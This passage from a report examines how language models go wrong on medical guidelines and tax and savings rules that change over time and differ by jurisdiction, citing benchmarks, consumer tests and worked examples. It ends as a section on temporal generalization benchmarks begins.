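Specialist societies, government health bodies and international organisations write most clinical guidelines. A panel gathers the studies on a question, judges how far to trust them, and agrees on recommendations. Many panels use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence (from very low to high) separately from the strength of the recommendation (strong or conditional). A revision may change only the strength. If a panel changes "doctors should offer this drug" to "doctors may consider this drug", a model that relies on the old version will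 present an optional treatment as standard care.

Managers in Brazil's public health system have to follow the health ministry's guidelines, according to *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026). Elsewhere, doctors may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, for example when a patient has several illnesses. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI, points out that guidelines don't describe the best treatment for an individual.

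Some guidelines go years between editions, while others change every few months. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* that the main US guideline for the most common type of lung cancer goes through four to six versions a year. Many doctors rely on reference works that summarise guidelines and new evidence, and these also change quickly. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared US editions of one such work, BMJ Best Practice, from December 2025 and September 2026. The publisher revised 283 topics in those nine months, and 140 of the revisions changed the clinical advice.

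Few doctors can read all of this, which is one reason practice lags behind the guidelines. In the same study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, and only 50.5% of the plans fully matched BMJ Best Practice. More than half of the cases needed hospital or specialist care, so that figure makes the physicians look worse than they are. The gap still matters for language models, because they are trained on descriptions of what doctors do as well as on the guidelines.

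### A blood pressure of 134/84

Suppose a healthy 45-year-old has an average blood pressure of 134/84 at the clinic. The diagnosis depends on the guideline:

| Guideline | Category for 134/84 | Hypertension starts at |
|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, 2025 | Stage 1 hypertension | 130/80 |
| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | Elevated blood pressure | 140/90 |
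| European Society of Hypertension, 2023 | High-normal | 140/90 |
| NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England | No hypertension | 140/90 |

A person with blood pressure between 130/80 and 140/90 has hypertension under the US guideline but not under the NICE guideline used in England, and two European societies use different names for this range. The US guideline recommends changes in diet and exercise, then a drug if the pressure is still 130/80 or more after three to six months, even for someone at low risk of heart disease. The European Society of Cardiology recommends drugs at this level only for people at high risk. NICE recommends measuring again within five years, or sooner if the reading is close to 140/90.

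The American answer also depends on the date. Until November 2017, US doctors called 134/84 "prehypertension", so a model could give an outdated American answer that resembles the current European ones.

Differences like this persist even though the experts read the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. US doctors estimate fracture risk using bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses about fifty besides bone density, age and gender. More training data won't settle which method is right, because each is right where it applies. A good answer to the blood pressure question would name the guideline: "Under the 2025 US guideline, 134/84 is stage 1 hypertension. In England, doctors following NICE wouldn't diagnose hypertension."

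### Childhood vaccination in the United States

Naming the country isn't always enough, because medical guidance can also differ within it. In the United States, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended nearly the same childhood vaccines for decades, and most states followed them. In May 2025 the federal government stopped recommending that all healthy children be vaccinated against COVID-19 and left the decision to parents and clinicians. In August the academy recommended the vaccine for every child aged 6 to 23 months. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice.

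The differences then grew. Until December 2025, the CDC advised vaccinating every baby against hepatitis B at birth. It then left the decision to parents and clinicians if the mother had tested negative for the virus, while the academy and the western states kept recommending the birth dose for all newborns. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of diseases covered by its recommendations for every child from 17 to 11, and the academy published its own, longer schedule. In March a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the January changes while a lawsuit by the academy and other medical groups continued. A higher court can lift the suspension at any time, so an assistant has to look up the federal position on the day it is asked.

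Parents in Seattle who ask whether their newborn should have the hepatitis B vaccine could therefore get different correct answers for the same place and day. Filtering documents by place and date won't settle which answer to give, but an issuer field in the document store can keep the two schedules distinct. The store shouldn't mark the academy's schedule as replacing the CDC's just because it is newer, since neither body can repeal the other's advice. An assistant should tell the parents what each body recommends, then ask if they have a particular purpose in mind. If they want to know what a school requires, the answer depends on state law rather than either schedule.

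### Outdated findings in a model's memory

Much medical advice rests on systematic reviews, which combine the results of all sound studies on a question. The Cochrane Collaboration, the best-known publisher of such reviews, updates many of them. In a 2011 review, it called for larger trials of long-term antibiotics for preventing repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 it had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and bacteria may become resistant.

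Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and found that the verdict had changed for 512 of them. They asked eight models whether research supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

The researchers conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge, but these percentages are weak evidence for that. With three possible verdicts, a model that guessed at random would pick the outdated one a third of the time. The models may simply have known little about these questions. Better evidence comes from OLMo 2's publicly searchable training data, where the titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. Some models also cited decade-old Cochrane reviews to support their answers.

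### What earlier guidelines recommended

Sometimes the older recommendation is the right answer. A lawyer assessing whether a doctor was negligent in 2019 needs the guideline that applied then, and a researcher reading old patient records needs the guideline from that time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both current and past recommendations. It uses 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between successive editions of guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

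When asked about current advice, GPT-5 chose the old recommendation 15% of the time and one of the two invented answers 3% of the time, so most of its errors were outdated advice. Models did worse on newer guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. The researchers suggest that training data contains little about newer guidelines, so a model may not know a guideline published a year before its cutoff.

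When the question named the year of the older edition, accuracy was about a quarter to a half of what it was for current advice. The researchers then asked about every year from 2000 to 2026 to see whether models switched from the old recommendation to the new one in the right year. GPT-5 did so in about 4% of cases, and 78% of its patterns made no chronological sense. This is a very strict test, since each pattern consists of 54 answers and a few stray answers could spoil it. But the result suggests that the model had learned the recommendations without reliably learning their dates.

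Access to search tools helped less than one might expect:

| Model and tools | Current advice | Past advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no tools | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

ToolUniverse and Biomni are ready-made research tools that can search the medical literature. In one failure, the system found the right guideline, but a general web search added other documents and the model gave the wrong answer. These models are fairly old, and a search restricted to the named organisation and year would probably do better.

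### Recognising a revision and applying it

A model that finds a new guideline also has to work out what changed. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called ChronoEvo. They started from the chains of guidelines that Guan and colleagues had assembled and kept pairs in which one edition directly revised another. GPT-5 then compared the full texts and extracted 1,849 changes in recommendations, of which 1,709 remained after it checked each one in a separate step.

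The researchers sorted these changes into 12 kinds. Nearly a third (541) were additions. The other kinds were changes to diagnosis, procedures, doses or schedules, the strength of a recommendation, thresholds, and monitoring; wider patient groups; narrower patient groups; removals; replacements; and a small "other" category.

The study had three conditions. In the full-evidence condition, a model received the topic, the old recommendation with its year, and passages from the new guideline with its year, and had to write the updated recommendation. In the prior-only condition, it received the topic and the old recommendation, and in the closed-book condition, only the topic. The scores below come from the full-evidence condition, so they measure how well models use the right passages when given them.

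A grading model judged that an answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction or meaning of the change, and fully incorporated it if it included every clinically important part, such as who should have the treatment, at what dose and how strongly the panel recommends it. Suppose a panel used to recommend a vaccine for everyone over 60, and now recommends it for everyone over 75 and for people aged 60 to 75 with heart disease. The answer "It's now recommended from 75" recognises the revision but leaves out the younger patients with heart disease. The model also judged whether each answer was clinically correct, meaning consistent with the new recommendation.

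Here are seven of the 14 models:

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (a medical model) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

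Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, left out or distorted something important in more than a fifth of its answers. Larger models did better overall, but within a model family, the gap between the first and last columns barely shrank as size increased. For Qwen3, the gap was 32.3 points with 4 billion weights and 30.8 with 32 billion, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which may explain some of the omissions. "Minor omission" was among the common errors, and answers were less likely to be complete when the new recommendation was long. A deployer could reasonably try asking the model for every condition and exception, though the study didn't test this.

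### Why replacements went wrong

Qwen3-4B, the model studied in most detail, did worst on replacements, where a panel substitutes different advice on the same question. It recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1% (30 of 73). It fully incorporated 72.0% of removals, where the panel withdraws its advice without replacing it.

Replacements are probably harder because the model has to state the new advice with all its conditions as well as drop the old advice, and an error in either part makes the answer incomplete. The study didn't test this explanation, and the difference between kinds of revision is itself uncertain. Performance was significantly worse on replacements than on removals, but the overall variation among the 12 kinds of revision could be due to chance (P = 0.068).

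The evidence is firmer on which kinds of revision lead a model to repeat old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of its answers about changes in the strength of a recommendation and 10.6% of those about wider patient groups, compared with 3.0% for additions. This is probably because an addition has little old advice to repeat, while a change in strength leaves most of the old sentence intact.

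Zeng and colleagues then told the model to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. Clinically correct answers rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and answers that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. About 41% of the original answers were incomplete but only 6% contained outdated advice, so most of the incomplete answers had some other fault, and the prompt could not have raised full incorporation much.

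GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so anything it consistently missed or misjudged could affect the whole benchmark. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap between recognition and full incorporation barely changed, from 32.3 to 31.4 points. Two surgeons also graded 300 answers without seeing the automated grades. The sample overrepresented some kinds of case, including replacements. The surgeons judged that 92.3% of these answers recognised the revision and 52.0% fully incorporated it. GPT-5 had given 57.3% of the same answers full marks for incorporation, so its grading was, if anything, slightly lenient.

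Of the 144 answers the surgeons judged incomplete, 61 were clinically incorrect, while the other 83 were still consistent with the new guideline. Clinical correctness probably matters more to patients than completeness, and even GPT-5.6 Sol got about one in twelve answers clinically wrong when given the right passages.

### Retraining a model on new guidelines

A developer could instead train the new advice into the model. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tried this with the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time. They collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and trained each model on 50 that it didn't already know. Then they repeated the training questions and also asked about patients to whom the changes applied:

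| Model | Training questions | Questions about patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |

Two Gemini models correctly answered at most 22% of the questions about patients. One of GPT-4o's failures concerned the vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus. After training, it correctly answered that routine vaccination of healthy adults now started at 75. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60. The model had memorised the new threshold without applying it, so a deployer who tests only the question used in training will overestimate what the model has learned.

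The form of the training examples also matters. Huang and colleagues took recommendations from US cancer guidelines that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had rejected, and turned them into four types of exam question. Short-answer, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions each dealt with one patient. Extended matching questions presented several similar patients with one shared list of answers, so the model had to learn which advice belonged to which patient.

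The test consisted of 1,992 cases that required determining a cancer's stage. The original model got 57.6% right. Extended matching raised this to 64.8%, and the other formats raised it to between 61.5% and 62.7%. The advantage is modest, but extended matching also came first in a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B. On a separate test of general clinical conversations, extended matching slightly improved the model's score, whereas two methods for editing individual facts cut it by more than half.

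One of the tests was out of date. When experts checked its lung cancer questions, only 43.8% of the answers still agreed with the current guideline. Every retrained model scored lower on these questions than the original model, probably in part because retraining had taught it newer guidance that contradicted the outdated answers.

A guideline that changes every few months would need retraining just as often, so the cost has to be weighed against retrieval. Abonizio and colleagues compared the two on 178 official Brazilian guidelines. They had four models rewrite the guidelines as articles, paraphrases and questions, then trained Qwen2.5-14B on the result. The tests consisted of true-or-false statements, where guessing scores 50%, and open questions:

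| System | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overview, which summarises web results | 70.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, retrained | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original, with retrieval from the guidelines | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, retrained, with the same retrieval | 94.0% | 93.3% |

Retraining let a small model outperform much larger ones that hadn't been trained on Brazil's guidelines. The same model without retraining did slightly better when it could look things up in the guidelines, and this approach needs no retraining when the ministry changes one. Combining retraining with lookup gave the best results. Google's summaries did less well, even though they could draw on the whole web and the percentages exclude questions for which Google gave no summary, so the choice of documents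 seems to matter more than the number.

### Care outside the United States

Many tests of whether models follow guidelines use American or British ones. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) covers a wider range, with 32,155 recommendations from nine countries and regions as well as international bodies. Bergamaschi and colleagues measured the effect of place more directly. They found 731 points on which the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice differ, and wrote a US and an international version of each case. They also wrote 630 cases about recently revised US advice. Here are the average shares of fully acceptable answers from seven Gemini models, some of them calculated from the differences that the researchers report:

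| Information given to the model | Recently revised advice | US version | International version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case alone | 71% | 69% | 58% |
| The case and web search | 76% | 69% | 62% |
| The case and the right edition | 86% | 82% | 77% |

The prompt named the patient's region, but the models sometimes applied American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment even while using local terms, such as 999 for an ambulance in Britain. A patient could easily mistake such an answer for local advice. Search closed less than half of the gap between the two versions, partly because it also returned American and older pages.

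When given the wrong region's edition of a guideline, or a superseded one, the models scored lower than they did unaided. Outdated documents had a similar effect in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. Even with the right edition, the models made many errors. In the study's main test, on US cases, they did better with a short extract for the relevant stage of care than with the whole text, which covers many kinds of patient. The study comes from Google, whose Gemini models wrote the cases and graded the answers, though their grades exactly matched physicians' grades in 89% of a sample.

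HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes adaptation to local conditions in a broader test. For it, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). One of its seven themes, "global health", covers how well a model adapts its advice to local resources, norms and diseases, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Each criterion carries positive points for something the answer should contain or negative points for a mistake, and a grading model decides which criteria the answer meets:

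score = sum of the points for the criteria met ÷ sum of all the positive points

Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 9, 6 and 5 points and a penalty of 8. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but incurs the penalty scores (9 + 5 − 8)/20, or 0.3.

*Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.479 overall and 0.398 on global health in English. With the conversations translated into Japanese, it scored 0.446 overall and 0.338 on global health. The global health scores don't measure location-specific errors alone, because an answer can also lose points for ordinary medical mistakes or omissions.

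The criteria also depend on jurisdiction. In the same study, another model flagged only 17% of the conversations as needing changes for use in Japan, but flagged the criteria in 61% of cases. In a follow-up, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), physicians adapted 79 conversations and their criteria. For example, they replaced American blood pressure categories with Japanese ones and foreign emergency numbers with 119, Japan's ambulance number.

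One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil. Claude Opus 5.5 answered in Japanese, telling the user to call 119 and not to drive. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which required a Brazilian emergency number, and 0.84 under the Japanese criteria. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the Brazilian version of the emergency-call criterion, and 48 met the Japanese version.

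Average scores hid most of this. The adapted benchmark raised the mean score across all the models by only 0.027 and left their ranking much the same. But when the researchers graded identical answers under both sets of criteria, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they graded unchanged criteria twice. A hospital in Osaka could use the translated benchmark to rank models roughly, but not to find out which of their answers would be wrong for its patients.

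## Tax and personal finance: annual limits, retroactive changes and live prices

Tax looks easier to keep current than law or medicine. Governments set most rates and allowances for a whole tax year and publish them in advance, so a model with the right year's table should give the right answer. But a legislature can change the rules for a year that has already begun, or cancel a change before it starts. Many questions about money also concern savings rates and share prices, which move too fast for any annual table. The model needs something different in each case:

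| Figure | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for a tax year | UK ISA allowance | The tax year the user means |
| Changed during or after the year it governs | US standard deduction for 2025 | The tax year and a check for later laws |
| Moves daily or weekly | Best savings rate | A source read that day |

### Which tax year the question is about

For most people in the US, the tax year is the calendar year, and the return is due the following April. The UK's tax year runs from 6 April to 5 April, and an online return is due the following 31 January. People therefore often ask about a year that is already over. In December 2026, a self-employed plumber in Leeds needs the 2025–26 rules to fill in a tax return and the 2026–27 rules to decide how much to pay into a pension by 5 April. If the plumber asks "How much can I claim this year?", the question could be about either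 tax year.

A model that converts today's date into a tax year will give the wrong year's figures to most people who are filing a return. It can usually infer the right year from the task, since "my return" suggests a year that has ended and "before April" suggests the current one. If the year is still unclear, the model should state the tax year beside the figure.

### A deduction that rose halfway through the year

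The standard deduction is the amount that US taxpayers can subtract from their income without listing individual expenses. In October 2024 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that a single filer's deduction for 2025 would be $15,000. On 4 July 2025 a new law raised it to $15,750, retroactive to the start of the year. A single filer in the 22% tax bracket who still uses $15,000 will pay $165 too much (22% of $750).

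"What's the standard deduction for 2025?" names its year, and yet the correct answer changed that July. So one date isn't enough for questions like this, and the function from the start of the report needs two:

answer = f(question, tax year, date of the law, jurisdiction)

For a return filed today, the second date is today. An accountant checking whether a May 2025 estimate was reasonable when it was made needs the law as it stood then, which gives $15,000.

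Retroactive changes defeat some of the safeguards described earlier. A list of scheduled change dates would not have included 4 July. A document store that filters on effective and end dates would keep both figures, because both cover 1 January to 31 December 2025. The store has to record that $15,750 replaced $15,000, and the system has to discard any figure whose replacement covers the same period. Training data that ends in late 2025 probably includes both figures, but for more than eight months after the IRS announcement, every accurate page gave $15,000.

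Tax rates can also change partway through a tax year. On 30 October 2024 the UK government raised capital gains tax rates on shares from 10% and 20% to 18% and 24% for sales made on or after that day. Anyone who sold shares in the 2024–25 tax year needs to give the date of the sale, because the year alone doesn't determine the rate.

### A cut that the government cancelled

An Individual Savings Account (ISA) lets UK residents earn tax-free interest or investment gains. Adults can pay in up to £20,000 each tax year. In the Budget of 26 November 2025, the government announced that from 6 April 2027 savers under 65 would be able to put only £12,000 of that into cash ISAs. *Tax-free savings newsletter 19* (2025), an official bulletin, set out the new limit, and a government factsheet, *ISA reform 2027* (2026), explained the rules to stop people getting around it.

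The cut to the cash Isa limit for people under 65 never took effect. The Chancellor, John Healey, dropped it in the Budget of 28 October 2026, according to Wilson's *Chancellor announces cash Isa U-turn, but hikes savings tax further*. The tax authority, HMRC, has since confirmed that the limit for this group stays at £20,000, according to Financial News' *HMRC drops under-65 cash Isa cut* (2026).

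For eleven months, a careful answer about April 2027 had to take the saver's age into account. As of December 2026, the answer no longer depends on age, so asking for it wastes the user's time. A 40-year-old can put £20,000 into cash this tax year and, on current plans, the same next year.

A model whose knowledge ends in June 2026 will have learned about the cut but not the reversal. Knowing the schedule helped such a model with Florida's minimum wage, but here it leads the model to give the wrong limit confidently. Searching may not correct the mistake, because the results may include the factsheet, which is an official page, and recent news stories. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Backs Cut to Under-65 Cash ISA Limit to £12,000* (2026) appeared on 27 October and was out of date within about a day, but in early December it is still less than six weeks old. The law is also misleading, because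 ministers had already made the regulations for the cut, and the government will revoke them only from 6 April 2027.

A system should therefore treat every future rule as a plan, and search for news of a reversal before relying on the rule. If it can't search, it can say, "As of June 2026, the government planned to cut the limit to £12,000 for under-65s in April 2027," which is true even after the reversal. A document store needs a way to mark a rule as withdrawn, since a cancelled rule has no successor and never reaches its effective date. The rest of the page should stay, because the same newsletter also gives the overall ISA limit as £20,000 until April 2031, which the reversal didn't affect.

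### Income tax in Scotland

The ISA allowance is the same across the UK, but income tax bands are not, because the Scottish Parliament sets the rates and bands for the earnings of people who live in Scotland. In the 2026–27 tax year, an employee on £48,000 who gets a £1,000 bonus would pay £420 of income tax on it in Scotland, where the 42% rate starts at £43,662. In the rest of the UK, the bonus would fall in the 20% band and the tax would be £200.

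People in Scotland pay the UK-wide rates on savings interest, so a single tax return from Glasgow can need both Scottish and UK-wide rates. Scottish income tax depends on where a person's main home is, whereas the minimum wage depends on where the job is. Someone who commutes from Berwick-upon-Tweed, in England, to an office in Edinburgh doesn't pay Scottish income tax. Scottish taxpayer status applies to a whole tax year, so someone who moves from Glasgow to Newcastle in November, after spending most of the year in Scotland, pays Scottish rates on the whole year's earnings. A model that asked them "Where do you live?" in December would get an accurate answer and then use the wrong bands.

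*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, suggests that chatbots often miss differences in rules between the UK's four nations. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded their answers to 22 of the questions. Where the rules differed, several models gave one answer as if it applied everywhere. Models also sometimes presented outdated information as current. The questions ranged well beyond tax, so this is only indirect evidence about income tax bands.

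### The Which? tests

Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested chatbots on questions about money more than once. In a test run in September 2025 and published that November, it asked six tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The researchers used a UK internet address and a clean browser each time. Experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether it carried suitable warnings.

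In 2026 Which? gave the free versions of five tools 15 questions on personal finance alone, and marked them on similar criteria:

| Tool | 2025 overall score | 2026 overall score | 2026 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

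The two tests used different questions, so the results don't mean that the tools got worse. The 2025 score for AI Overviews also covers only the 28 questions for which Google showed one. The overall scores depend on clear layout as well as correct rules, so they don't show how many answers used rules that were out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction.

In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin reports that the tools often failed to recognise that rules can differ between parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions. In the 2026 test, Copilot and Google AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred someone looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.

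Which? also praised Copilot in 2026 for mentioning the "upcoming cut" to the ISA allowance. The praise was fair at the time, but the same answer would now be wrong, so both the answers to tax questions and the scheme for marking them need dates.

Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI said its own tests with search turned on gave different results. Both objections have some merit, and newer models have since replaced those used in both tests, so the results are most useful as a list of errors to check for.

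Other figures for this field are weaker. The financial technology firm Saturn found that AI models answered financial questions wrongly 57% of the time on average, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Saturn is a vendor, and the average doesn't separate outdated answers from other mistakes. Specialist tools haven't always done better. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, cited an informal Washington Post review in which chatbots from two leading tax preparation companies gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers up to half the time.

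### Savings rates that move every week

On 10 March 2026 a savings journalist asked the free version of ChatGPT for the best savings rate, and compared its replies with that day's data from Moneyfacts, a company that tracks financial products. Jenkin, in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, gives the results:

| Account | Top rate according to ChatGPT | Actual top rate |
|---|---|---|
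| Instant access | 4% to 4.5% | 5% |
| Instant-access cash ISA | Up to 4.39% | 4.55% |
| One-year fixed cash ISA | 4.1% to 4.3% | 4.2% |

Jenkin counts all three as wrong, which is a little harsh on the last one. ChatGPT made a worse error when he asked where to put £25,000. It named two accounts that supposedly paid 4.5%, but one paid 3.75%, so a saver would have earned £187.50 less over a year.

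The other suggestion, an account paying 4.5%, was reasonable for most of the money, because the account that paid 5% did so only on balances up to £3,000. But ChatGPT left out that the 4.5% rate included a temporary bonus and would later fall to 2.25%. The best rate depends on the date, how much the user has and how long they'll leave it in the account.

Stored knowledge is nearly useless for such questions, and a web page can go out of date almost as quickly. The article's table of top deals, dated a week after the test, lists an instant-access cash ISA at 4.66%, up from 4.55%. If a top rate changes once a week on average, the constant-rate formula gives an 86% chance that a two-week-old page is out of date. Wilson, who ran the 2026 test of 15 questions, said in an interview with Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that a chatbot may pull up a rate from weeks ago without detecting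 that it isn't the latest.

A system that answers these questions should get the rate from the bank or a data feed and say when it did so. Without such a source, it can leave out the figures and still explain how bonus rates and withdrawal limits work, which Jenkin found ChatGPT did fairly well.

The most instructive error in the test was about a limit that rarely changes. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme repays savers up to a set limit if a bank fails. That limit had been £85,000 since 2017 and rose to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. ChatGPT gave the old limit, repeated it when Jenkin asked directly, and found the new one only when he asked for its source. Even a figure that has held for almost nine years, and so looks safe for a model to answer from memory, can be out of date, and someone who asks only once would not find out.

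This mistake does limited harm. It might lead a saver with £100,000 in one bank to move £15,000 unnecessarily. If the limit had fallen, the same mistake would have left people's money unprotected.

### When the user supplies the wrong figure

The wrong number can also come from the user. In the 2025 test, Which? asked AI tools, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The allowance was actually £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the figure, and gave advice that could have led someone to break HMRC's rules by paying in too much. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all corrected it, and the last two also suggested what to do with the extra £5,000. Meta AI therefore did better on this question than ChatGPT, despite having the lowest overall score.

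A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the failures. The allowance had been £20,000 since April 2017, so that figure must have appeared many times in the models' training data. But the question asked how to invest the money, and a model can answer that fluently without checking the amount.

The planted figure had never been correct, which makes it an easy test. People are more likely to bring a number that used to be right, from last year's spreadsheet or an old news story, and then the model's memory may support the mistake. The opposite can also happen, when the user is up to date and the model isn't:

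| User's figure | What the model may have learned | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 ISA allowance (never correct) | £20,000 (correct) | Advising on £25,000 without checking |
| £12,000 cash ISA limit from April 2027 (cancelled) | £12,000 (cancelled) | Agreeing with the user |
| £120,000 deposit protection (correct) | £85,000 (out of date) | Telling the user they are wrong |

Telling a model to correct false premises would help with the £25,000 allowance but not with the cancelled limit, and it would make the mistake about deposit protection more likely. It is safer to tell the model to look up any amount, rate or deadline in the question that is set by a public rule, whether or not it agrees with the user. Agreement is weak evidence because both may have learned the figure from the same old pages.

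The correction has to come before the advice, because a user may act on the plan without reading a note at the end. A good reply to the Which? question could begin, "The ISA allowance for this tax year is £20,000, so £5,000 of your £25,000 will have to go somewhere else." But the model shouldn't insist that nobody can pay in £25,000, because some ISAs are flexible and let savers replace money they took out earlier in the same tax year without using more of the allowance.

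### American tax rules for Canadians

The report Wang and Suresh cite about US tax rules appearing in advice to Canadians rests on one accountant's story. In CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, describes a business owner who brought him a tax plan from an AI tool. The owner showed Lewis the prompt and the response, which clearly relied on US rules. Using the plan could have caused problems with the owner's tax filings. The article doesn't identify the tool or the plan, and the other two accountants in it describe different kinds of error.

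Dext's *Canadian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2026) reports that 50% of 500 accountants and bookkeepers surveyed knew of businesses that had lost money because of incorrect AI advice. Dext, which supplied the article, sells bookkeeping software and was launching an AI product in Canada. The article also says that 50% of businesses have lost money this way, but the survey doesn't show that. The result would be the same if each of those 250 respondents knew of only one such business. The survey also didn't count how often the advice was based on the wrong country's rules.

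Balakrishnan (2026) independently reports, in *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop*, that a financial adviser in British Columbia said chatbots often get Canadian rules wrong, including those on capital gains and withdrawals from registered retirement plans. The adviser didn't say whether the wrong answers followed American rules.

Which? provides better evidence of the problem, though from Britain. In its 2026 test, it asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without naming a country. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited US websites. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who followed the answer might leave out a condition the insurer expected them to declare. Wilson says in the interview with Rowe that the tools gave much better answers when the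 question mentioned the UK.

More than one country's tax rules can apply to the same user. The US taxes its citizens on their income wherever they live. An American in London can hold an ISA and owe no UK tax on the interest, but may still owe US tax on it because the US doesn't recognise the exemption. The two countries' tax years also have different dates. The answer to "Is my ISA tax-free?" can therefore be yes for UK tax and no for US tax. A model that knows only the user's address will give the UK answer, so it should first ask whether the user is a US citizen or has to file a tax return in another country.

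## Testing whether a model handles time and place well

A deployer can learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes by asking it a few questions about wages or tax limits, but needs a larger test to learn how often it makes them. Researchers have built several tests of temporal generalization, which is how well a model performs on text and facts from periods outside its training data. These tests measure quite different abilities, and a model could do well on most of them and still quote last year's minimum wage to a barista in Seattle.

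### Predicting newer text

*Mind the Gap* (2021), an early study of temporal generalization, tested language models on text from after their training period. People use models on text written after training, so a fair test should use such text too. Models of that time predicted text less well the longer after their training period it was written. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found the same pattern in three collections of text, and performance fell faster towards the future than towards the past.

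How accurately a model predicts text is a poor measure of whether it knows the rules. Seattle's announcement of its 2026 minimum wage probably differs from the previous year's by only a few digits and dates, so a model could predict nearly every word and still get the wage wrong.

FreshBench, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, introduced, combines text prediction with forecasting. For text, it uses a relative of perplexity:

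bits per character = −Σ log p(wordᵢ | all the words before it) ÷ number of characters

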